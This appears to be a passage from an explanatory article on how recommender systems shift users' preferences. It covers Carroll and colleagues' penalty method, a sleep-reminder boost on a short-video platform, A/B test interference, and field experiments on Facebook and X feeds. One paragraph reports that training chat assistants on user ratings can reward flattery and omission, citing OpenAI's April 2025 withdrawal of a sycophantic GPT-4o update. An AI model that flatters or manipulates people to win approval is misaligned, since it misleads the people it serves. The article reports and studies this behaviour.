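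The operator then uses the network in place of real users. The new recommender proposes a list, and the operator samples a simulated choice from the network, adds it to the history and repeats. This forecasts how preferences would develop under a recommender that no real person has used.

To judge the forecast, the researchers compare it with changes they consider safe. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is how her preferences would develop if she saw random items, which they call natural preference shifts. The distance from a baseline is the value of the chosen items to the user as she has become, minus their value to the user as she would have been:

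distance = Σ (value under actual preferences − value under safe preferences)

In the two-month example, measuring value in clicks, the commentary feed earns 20 clicks in the first month and 50 in the second. If she had kept her initial taste, it would have earned 20 in each month. The distance is 30 for the commentary feed and 0 for the news feed.

In the last step, the operator trains the recommender on engagement plus the value of the same items under each baseline. If a random feed would have left the user's taste unchanged, commentary scores 70 + 40 + 40 = 150 and news scores 60 + 60 + 60 = 180, so the recommender now does better by showing news.

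Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The table gives the average value of what users chose, measured first by their taste at the time and then by the two baselines.

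| Training | Current taste | Initial taste | Taste under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by moving users to tastes that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their initial tastes, what users ended up choosing was worth about nothing. The penalty reversed this but cut engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the short-sighted system's score. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few operators would accept it voluntarily, considering that Pinterest's team counts a gain of 0.36% as a success.

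These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used only the network trained on 7,500 simulated histories, they overestimated the combined score of the long-horizon recommender trained without a penalty, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36. They still correctly ranked the penalised version far higher.

The researchers chose a setting in which changing users would benefit the recommender, so the results cannot show how often this is true on a real platform. The method also needs a realistic rule for how people choose, and logs from a variety of recommenders. The random baseline is debatable because, in simulations by Jiang and colleagues, even random recommendations slowly pushed interests to extremes. A random feed may therefore not show how someone would have developed without a recommender. The penalty also applies to welcome changes, such as a new love of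 classical music.

### Whose preferences should count

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues asks which version of a person should judge a system that changes her. In the two-month example, the answer decides which feed is better:

| Who judges both months | News | Commentary |
|---|---|---|
| The user as she was before | 60 | 40 |
| The user as she is in each month | 60 | 70 |
| The user as she is at the end | 60 | 100 |

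Reinforcement learning on clicks roughly scores each recommendation by the user's taste at the time. The paper's example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos but would become a believer if he saw them. He rates the first at −100 and each later one at +100. The running total is −100, 0 and then 100, so the recommender gains by converting him if he watches at least three videos.

Judging by Bob's final taste is even worse, because the system can then ignore his original objection entirely. Developers do something similar when they train chat assistants on people's ratings, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such training can reward assistants for flattering people, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because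 it had made the model too flattering. The company believed that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Users may have enjoyed praise all along, though, so the case shows how training can favour answers that win approval more clearly than it shows a change in users' preferences.

Judging a recommender by users' original tastes locks people into those tastes, although it seems the safest option. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when training starts, the system keeps showing them to him, and if he later loses interest, it draws him back. This standard can also make people miserable. Derek, another of the paper's characters, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

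The paper examines five further options, and each has its own difficulty:

| What the system should serve | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The tastes the user would have had without it | It cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her harmfully |
| Her taste at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how it develops | Almost any action may break the condition |
| Her reaction to the next recommendation only | Clickbait still pays |
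| One set of preferences considered correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of her that could exist, each of which must be at least as well off as without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The last option is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits influence as long as no version of the person would object, which could allow the influence of a good language tutor. In Bob's case it permits only leaving him alone. They say that if no action passes this test, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

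## How a temporary boost can retrain the system

An operator can change what a recommender learns by boosting a few videos for a week, without altering its training goal. The best-documented case is the Chinese short-video platform's sleep-reminder campaign. To show concern for its users' sleep, the platform worked with 28 celebrities, mostly actors and singers, on reminder clips of under 30 seconds. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it boosted these clips for a random 10% of users. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 from the other 90%, during the campaign and for eight weeks afterwards.

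The boost was an addition to the ranking score:

score = f(user, video, context) + b × (1 if the boost applies, otherwise 0)

Here *f* is the usual score and *b* is a fixed amount that the platform did not reveal to the researchers. For users in the treated group, the platform boosted only reminder clips between 1 and 5 a.m., and stopped once the user had received one. Each user therefore got at most one boosted clip, in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

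A higher score did not guarantee a place in the feed. About two-thirds of the sample opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. at least once that week, but only 18.48% of the treated group received a reminder. In the control group, 2.26% received one, because the reminder clips could still rank high enough on their ordinary scores.

### More late-night use for at least eight weeks

During the campaign week, late-night use rose 14.75% in the treated group, which also spent 2.18% more time on the app overall than the control group. For someone who spends the typical 1.8 hours a day on the app, that is a little over two extra minutes a day.

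These averages include the large majority of treated users who never received a reminder. If the boost affected only the roughly 16% of the group who received a short clip because of it, their late-night use must have risen by an amount equal to 93% of the average user's. Those people were all awake and on the app at night, so the rise was probably smaller as a percentage of their own usual use. Luo and colleagues call the effects unusually large for such a small change to the feed.

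| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| 1 | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| 2 | +6.14% | +0.80% |
| 4 | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| 6 | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| 8 | +3.60% | no clear effect |

(The campaign-week figures differ slightly from those above because these estimates use weekly data.) Half of the late-night effect disappeared as soon as the boost ended, and the rest faded slowly. The late-night effect is clearly statistically significant in every week. The effect on total use is much less certain. It is barely significant in several of the weeks after the campaign, and is no longer significant by week 7.

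The campaign backfired only among people who were already in the habit of watching at night, increasing their late-night use. Among people who had stayed off the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use fell by about 2%, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

### Forced exploration and the inaction zone

Luo and colleagues explain the result as "forced exploration". Before the campaign, they argue, the system underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content and, without exploration, had little chance to correct this. The boost showed these users celebrity videos, and the log recorded that some of them watched with interest. The next model update raised the estimates of their interest and gave more places to celebrity videos and related content. The new estimates remained after the boost ended.

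Their formal model adds a further obstacle. It assumes that changing the feed is costly, so the platform does so only when a user's estimated taste has moved far enough. Let m₀ be the old estimate of the share of celebrity content a user wants, and θ the share she really wants. After new data arrive, the estimate on average becomes

m = (1 − ω) × m₀ + ω × θ

where ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. The estimate has moved by ω × (θ − m₀), so the feed changes only if

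ω × |θ − m₀| > Δ

where Δ is the smallest change worth making. The researchers call the range in which nothing happens the inaction zone.

Suppose the feed contains 2% celebrity videos, the user would like 6%, and Δ is one percentage point. Routine data with ω = 0.1 move the estimate of her preference to 2.4%, a change smaller than Δ, so the feed stays at 2%. Campaign data with ω = 0.5 move the estimate to 4%, and the feed rises to match. The feed stays at 4% after the boost ends, because a return to 2% would need new evidence that she wants less.

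Luo and colleagues treat the cost of updating as a modelling device and did not measure it. The explanation may work without it, since a lack of data is enough to keep an underestimate in place, and many operators update their models on a schedule even when little has changed. The inaction zone also fits the weekly estimates rather poorly, because it predicts a lasting step in engagement, while the measured effect halved within a week and kept shrinking.

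### Did retraining cause the rise?

The researchers did not see the model's updates. They inferred them from what the feeds contained, which differed between the groups long after the ranking rules had become the same again:

| Category | Share of control group's feed | Change in campaign week | Change in weeks 1–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
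| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Cars | 2.33% | −1.47% | −1.79% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

The changes are relative to the control group's share, so they are small in absolute terms. In a feed of 400 videos, games gained about 0.6 places a day after the campaign, and celebrity entertainment gained one place every three weeks.

This is the best evidence for retraining. If the clips had just been a novelty, interest should have faded as they became familiar. Persuading people that late-night viewing was fun would not obviously explain why their feeds contained more anime and fewer cars. Across 38 categories, the ones that celebrity fans had already been getting in their feeds tended to gain the most. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change, so users had probably not become more attached to the whole app.

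The share of recommended videos that users played rose about as much for pets and fitness as for celebrity entertainment. Luo and colleagues also considered whether the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, but then the rise should have been mainly in celebrity videos and similar content.

But other results in the same table count against the researchers' account. Games gained more than celebrity videos from the beginning, and after the campaign their relative gain was almost seven times as large. If the system had discovered a hidden taste for celebrities, celebrity videos should have gained the most and kept their gain.

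Late-night use might explain part of the pattern. If people watch more games and anime at 2 a.m. and more videos about cars and books in the afternoon, anything that keeps them up will change their daily mix, even if the system has learned nothing about celebrities. The category figures cover whole days, so they cannot rule this out. But it is unlikely to explain everything, because the extra late-night use halved after the campaign while the shift towards games stayed the same.

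The researchers also predicted that users whose feeds had contained a middling amount of celebrity content before the campaign would respond most, because the system knew least about their tastes. They divided users into five groups by that amount. The share of celebrity videos did not rise in the group that started with the most, rose by 1.13% and 1.71% in the next two groups, and rose by 0.62% in the two groups with the least. This looks like the predicted pattern, but the differences are too small to distinguish from chance, so they lend the theory little support.

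It is harder to explain how the system could learn so much about one person from one clip. The platform collected many responses to the clips, and the parts of the model that all users share could learn from them. But those parts also produce the control group's feeds, so shared learning would have changed both groups' feeds. A lasting difference between the groups has to come from what the system stored about each treated user, or from the users themselves. A user may have watched the clip, been shown a video of another actor in the next batch, watched that too, and so on. She may equally have followed the actor, or got used to staying up later.

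Users do change in ways that a recommender's memory cannot explain. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), a field experiment on the music service Spotify, found that personalised recommendations also affected what people looked for on their own. As with Ana's climbing videos, a changed feed does not show whether the user or the model changed first.

Retraining probably explains a good part of the change in the feeds. How much of the extra late-night viewing it caused is unknown.

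### How a boost reaches people who never received it

Evidence from another platform supports the claim that boosts become training data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on a large global recommender whose operator boosted newly published content in some randomly chosen countries but not in others. During the test, users in countries without the boost watched more newly published content where their viewing overlapped most with that of users in boosted countries.

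People in these countries had not received the boost, so it could not have changed their habits directly. It probably affected them through the shared training data. Users in boosted countries responded to new videos, and the model then recommended those videos to similar users elsewhere. The evidence is still a correlation between countries, and a video that becomes popular in one country can also reach another through links and word of mouth.

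Such leaks are a problem for A/B tests, in which an operator gives two random groups different versions of a product and compares the results. The comparison is valid only if one group's version does not affect the other group, which is not the case when both versions learn from the same log. Brennan and colleagues call this symbiosis bias. In the sleep-reminder experiment, a leak would have made the control group more like the treated group, so Luo and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound. That is reasonable for the size of the effect, but it does not help identify the cause.

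When two algorithms learn from the same log during a test, the worse one can look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves this for a simple kind of recommender. Suppose algorithm A never explores, while algorithm B gives 2% of its places to uncertain items. During the test, A learns from B's trials without giving up any places of its own, so A gets more clicks and the operator launches it for everyone. The trials then stop, and A starts to miss interests it has no data on. In the paper's model, an algorithm that never explores keeps falling further behind while it runs alone, but its total loss is limited when it shares data with one that explores.

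They also propose a warning sign. If average results across all users get worse as the operator gradually gives the apparent winner to more of them, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

Small test groups cause a related error. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) of the games platform Roblox describe a redesign of thumbnails (preview images) that had no clear effect in two rounds of tests but a positive one after launch. They suggest that creators made better thumbnails once everybody had the new format, and that the favoured content then gained more exposure and engagement. They give no figures and do not explain how they measured the effect after launch, so the example is plausible but does not demonstrate the error.

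Training each algorithm only on its own group's data stops the leak but gives both algorithms less to learn from, which hurts the one with the smaller group more. Assigning whole countries to one version, as in the test of recent content, keeps more data together but makes the estimates less precise.

An operator can also split the content, so that each group of users sees only its own half of the catalogue. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports a month-long test of this kind on a platform with billions of users. Reserving one place in the feed for new items led creators to upload more, which a test that split only the users would not have detected.

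Other methods keep the shared log but correct it. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes predicting how likely each record is to have come from either group and weighting it accordingly. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, applied a simpler rule to online ad auctions. Their system keeps a record from the other group only if the two models roughly agree on which ad to show and how much to bid. In a live test, models trained this way came closer to the results of an interference-free model than models trained on all the data or only on their own group's data. The best cut-off for agreement depended on the setting, so an operator would have to search for it each time.

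### What short tests miss

A test with no leaks can still end too soon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Companies run tests for three days to three months, and most last two weeks or less. The participants agreed that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. At Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the one at two months in 95% of 200 tests.

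The exceptions often involve the quality of the content:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent some users only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality measures from ranking for some users | Activity was higher after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |

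In each case, a two-week test would have favoured the version that people eventually used less. The experts' view that such reversals are rare also rests on limited evidence, because companies run few long tests and usually stop those that show large early effects.

An early test result can have the right direction but greatly understate the size of an effect. According to the workshop's participants, when a social network changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows along an exponential curve towards that size, a one-week test would show 15% of it, a two-week test 28%, and a three-month test 88%. An operator might therefore drop a worthwhile change, or keep a harmful one, because the first two weeks showed little effect.

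The sleep-reminder campaign would have failed a short test because late-night use rose immediately. A one-week test would have missed what happened after the boost ended, when most operators stop measuring.

### Separating what users learned from what the system learned

More than a decade ago, Google worked out how to measure slow changes in users. Its search team wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads. Running a longer test was not enough, because seasons and software updates also changed the results, often by more than the users' learning did.

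*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. One is a post-period, in which two groups that have seen different ads for about three months both see the same ads. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what people learned earlier.

The other solution gives results while the test is still running. Every day, Google picked a fresh random set of users who normally saw the old version and gave them the new version for that day only. It compared them with people who had been seeing the new version all along. If the one-day group clicks on 10 ads per 1,000 and the long-term group clicks on 9, long exposure has made people 10% less likely to click.

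The studies showed that users' willingness to click drifted towards a new level, which depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes this to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the team says was good for users and the business.

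Longer tests have their own weaknesses. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* warns of survivorship bias, which arises when a change drives some people away and the analysis covers only those who stayed. Browsers also lose the cookies that identify users, so people drop out of their group. A recommender keeps learning during the test, so after six months the test may no longer compare the two versions it started with.

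Many platforms also keep a holdout group, which gets none of the changes they test. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, explains that platforms use this group to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes. But if the holdout group's recommendations come from a model trained on everyone's behaviour, the changes will affect those recommendations too.

Most companies therefore try to predict long-term effects from early signs, which can go wrong once staff start trying to improve those signs directly. One workshop participant described a team that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment.

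Google's post-period method does not apply directly to a personalised feed. After the sleep-reminder campaign, both groups had the same ranking rules again, but their feeds still differed because the system had stored different histories for them. The difference between the groups in those eight weeks therefore reflects both what users had learned and what the system had learned about them.

To find out whether retraining or a change in users' own habits kept late-night use high, the platform could have deleted the campaign week's responses from the training data for a random half of the treated users. If late-night use had then returned to normal in that half and stayed high in the other, retraining would have been the cause. If it had stayed equally high in both, the cause would have been the change in users' habits.

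## What field experiments found about lasting effects on opinions and habits

An operator can see viewing habits in its log, but learning whether a feed has changed people's opinions requires surveying them. The largest attempt to do this so far took place around the 2020 American presidential election. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with 17 outside academics on a series of studies, several of which changed the feeds of consenting users and surveyed them repeatedly.

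Meta paid for the research and helped choose the questions. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur. Wagner judged that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence, but that the studies were rigorous and carefully checked.

### Switching the algorithm off in 2020

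In the experiment most relevant to ranking, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group on each platform saw a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual algorithm.

The chronological group spent substantially less time on the platforms and moved some of that time to TikTok and YouTube. In their Facebook feeds, the share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil posts dropped by almost half, but posts from sources that Facebook considered untrustworthy rose by more than two-thirds.

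The surveys showed no matching change in attitudes. One of the main outcomes was affective polarization, which means disliking the other party and its supporters more than one's own. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, polarization on political issues, knowledge about the election or self-reported voting.

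Two related experiments on Facebook found no measurable change in people's attitudes. In one, Meta removed reshared posts from people's feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports the other, in which Meta cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of the 23,377 users in the study. Those users saw less uncivil language and more posts from the other political side, but none of the eight attitudes studied changed measurably.

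These experiments are large, so "no measurable change" rules out all but fairly small effects. Guess and colleagues had enough participants to detect a shift in affective polarization of 0.032 standard deviations, but they could have missed a smaller one. (A standard deviation is the typical distance between one person's answer and the average.)

UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) quotes a joint statement by the project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. They suggested that a few months may be too short, that the platforms had already been around for years, or that people also get information elsewhere. Iyer reports another possibility from the study, which is that someone with a chronological feed still sees posts by friends who are reading and passing on what the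 algorithm shows them.

### The 63 emergency changes

In September 2024, the journal Science printed a letter questioning one result of the feed study it had published. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these "break-glass" measures, which altered the feed they used as their comparison.

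The letter's evidence comes from Facebook data on views of news from over a thousand outlets. From the election in early November until March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than before or after that period. The original experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of this difference.

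The measures were probably active for about 50 of the experiment's 90 days. If they cut untrustworthy content by 24% on those days, then by a rough calculation, the algorithmic feed without the measures would still have averaged about 32% less of it than the chronological feed. If the cut had applied on all 90 days, the difference would have been 22%. The ordinary algorithm may therefore have filtered out some untrustworthy content too. The comparison is loose, though, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge of election rumours could have made the drop look larger than it was.

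Guess and colleagues replied that their conclusions stood. They said they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their article had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Meta said it had been open about the measures. Wagner recalled that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but that the research team had not discussed them much.

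The reply is correct, but it doesn't address what most readers wanted to know, which is what Facebook's normal algorithm does to people. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily cleaned up. This also weakens the finding on attitudes, because the normal algorithm's effects might have differed more from those of the chronological feed. Meta has not published the timing and effect of most of the 63 changes, so outsiders cannot correct for them.

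### Switching it on and off at X in 2023

All the users in the 2020 feed experiment had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could only test the effect of removing it. If an algorithm has its main effect early on, for instance by leading people to follow new accounts, an experiment that removes it years later will miss that effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and of switching it off. They didn't need X's help because the app let users choose between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned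 each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

The study combined two experiments. One compared people who stayed on the chronological feed with people who switched from it to the algorithmic feed. The other compared people who stayed on the algorithmic feed with people who switched it off.

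| % of users who... | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Difference | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | +5.2 | 80.5 | 78.9 | −1.6 |
| shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | +4.7 | 43.3 | 44.3 | +0.9 |
| thought the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | +5.5 | 23.4 | 22.4 | −1.0 |
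| had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | +7.4 | 41.0 | 40.2 | −0.8 |
| followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | +3.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 | +0.2 |
| followed a political activist | 12.0 | 14.4 | +2.3 | 12.5 | 11.8 | −0.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures. The row on priorities is an average score, because a person could share some Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and not others.)

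Switching the algorithm on made opinions more conservative on every political question in the table, while switching it off changed almost nothing. An index combining all the questions about policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations when the algorithm was switched on and by a statistically insignificant 0.02 when it was switched off.

Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change in either direction. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, people were more likely to reject the investigations into Trump but no more likely to call themselves Republicans or to dislike Democrats. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are too settled to change in a few weeks, whereas views on current news are more flexible. The shift in views came mostly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample is too small to compare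 these groups reliably.

To see what the algorithm was promoting, the researchers used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds of several hundred participants. A language model then labelled the posts:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
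| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, which fits a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The algorithm added conservative posts at a faster rate than liberal ones, but the shift from newsroom posts to activist posts was larger. The tilt toward conservative posts resembles a finding by Epstein and colleagues a year later that X's algorithm favoured posts expressing security and tradition.

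Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the political effect was a by-product of engagement ranking, which promoted whatever drew the most reactions. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which is consistent with his view but does not exclude a deliberate political preference. The same ranking might favour the left in another country or year.

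### Do the accounts people follow explain the difference?

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It shows a user posts by conservative activists she has never heard of, and she follows some of them. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she still sees their posts, so she has no particular reason to go back to her earlier opinions. Someone who has used the algorithm for years already follows such accounts when an experimenter switches it off.

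Several findings support this. People who switched the algorithm on followed a larger number of conservative activists, but their following of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change. At the end of the experiment, the researchers also checked the chronological feeds of these people, who had been using the algorithmic feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. A chronological feed shows only posts from followed accounts, so this difference must come from whom people followed and how often those accounts posted.

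The levels in the first table also fit an effect that builds up within weeks and then stays. After seven weeks, 40.9% of the people who had switched the algorithm on lacked a positive view of Zelensky, compared with 41.0% of long-standing algorithm users. However, long-standing users of the two feeds also differ in age and education, so the match might be a coincidence.

Other experiments had people quit a platform, which removes the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarized. But about half of that effect came from a question about how often the news had helped them understand each side, which measures what they saw more than how they felt. In another, from the 2020 Meta project, quitting Facebook lowered reported support for Trump, but the result missed the significance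 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The inference that the effect persists is the weakest part of the argument, because no participant switched the algorithm on, then off again, and then answered a survey. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from a different group, who were already using the algorithm before the study began. A third stage, in which the users newly switched to the algorithm returned to their old feed for seven weeks, would have tested it directly.

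New follows also seem too rare to explain the whole change in opinion during the experiment. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, while the share without a positive view of Zelensky rose by 7.4 points. Some people who already followed conservative accounts will have followed more of them, which this measure would miss. But much of the effect probably came directly from the posts the algorithm showed, and nobody knows how long that part would last.

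The estimate for follows is also rather fragile because it is based on the 556 people from the chronological group who shared their account names. A difference of 3.7 points therefore amounts to about ten people.

The asymmetry may instead have arisen because the two groups differed from the start. The 24% on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were somewhat older, better educated and more often white, and they used X more for serious news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure everything. A strong wish for control, for example, might affect both which feed someone picks and how they react to losing it. Such differences also mean that the effect of switching the algorithm on might be larger or smaller for a typical new user, who would start with it on by default.

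Some of these differences could also be due to chance. Four of the six differences for switching the algorithm on have p-values between 0.02 and 0.03, so if the algorithm had no effect, a difference that large would appear about once in 40 attempts. A survey with many questions is likely to produce a few such results by chance. The combined index is stronger evidence because its p-value is 0.004 and it leaves no room for selecting only the questions with the strongest results.

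A significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in the other does not by itself show that the two effects differ, especially as the chronological group was only a third as large. If switching off fully undid switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. On the combined index they add up to 0.14 standard deviations, nearly three times the typical chance variation of about 0.05, so the asymmetry looks real. On the question about Trump alone, they add up to 4.5 points, with a typical chance variation of about 2.7, so that result could be due to chance.

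About 85% of participants said they had stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of the smaller group tracked by the extension were on the right one. Non-compliance makes the groups more alike, so it could have hidden a small effect of switching off but is unlikely to have created an effect of switching on.

### Re-ranking feeds from outside the company

Switching a user from one feed to another changes the politics, news, entertainment and strangers' posts they see all at once. To test the effect of one of these, researchers have to change the ranking. In 2024, two teams did this without the platforms' cooperation, using browser extensions that intercepted the posts sent to a user's computer and rearranged them before they appeared on the screen.

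Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted hostile political posts on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

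The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with an unchanged feed, one group had hostile posts moved far down their feeds for a week, and another saw extra hostile posts that matched their own politics. Each group had its own control group.

| | Change in hostile posts seen | Change in warmth towards the other party (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
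| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.1 degrees |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.5 degrees |

Both changes in warmth were statistically significant, but only barely, and they were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The two treatments had effects of about the same size, although removing 91% of the hostile posts took away nearly 10% of the feed and increasing them by 23% added only about 2.5%. Adding hostile posts may do more harm than removing them does good, or the added posts may have had an unusually strong effect because they came from the user's own side. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the difference in effect per post could also be due to chance.

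Piccardi and colleagues took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended, so it is unknown whether the change lasted. The effect on anger and sadness appeared even faster and faded sooner. People reported less of both in short surveys inside the cleaner feed, but the difference was no longer significant when they looked back on the week afterwards. The effect on use of X is unclear. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in time spent or likes, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

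Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and broader test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They invited other researchers to propose better ranking algorithms, chose three and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension applied these algorithms to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people using desktop computers. Each of the 9,386 participants got one of the five algorithms or the platforms' normal ranking.

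| Algorithm | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats |
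| Add News | Added news from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed |

Across all five algorithms combined, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on the thermometer. Part of this came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement. Only two of the algorithms had a significant effect individually: Add News (0.044 standard deviations) and the one that also moved toxic posts down (0.042). The estimates for the other three were in the same direction.

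Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance and found significant changes in three. One was polarization. Another was people's experience of the platforms, which got slightly worse, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive ranking doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform. News knowledge did not improve, even among people whose feeds contained the extra news.

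The effect on polarization is tiny and close to the threshold of statistical significance. Both teams compare their results with the slow growth of hostility between American parties. A 1.5-degree effect reverses about two and a half years of that growth, and a 2.1-degree effect about three. This comparison makes the effects sound larger than they are, because hostility typically grows by only 0.6 or 0.7 degrees a year on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to do more, since their extension could not change what people saw on their phones, where they do most of their scrolling. That seems likely, though nobody has tested it.

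### Short experiments with YouTube recommendations

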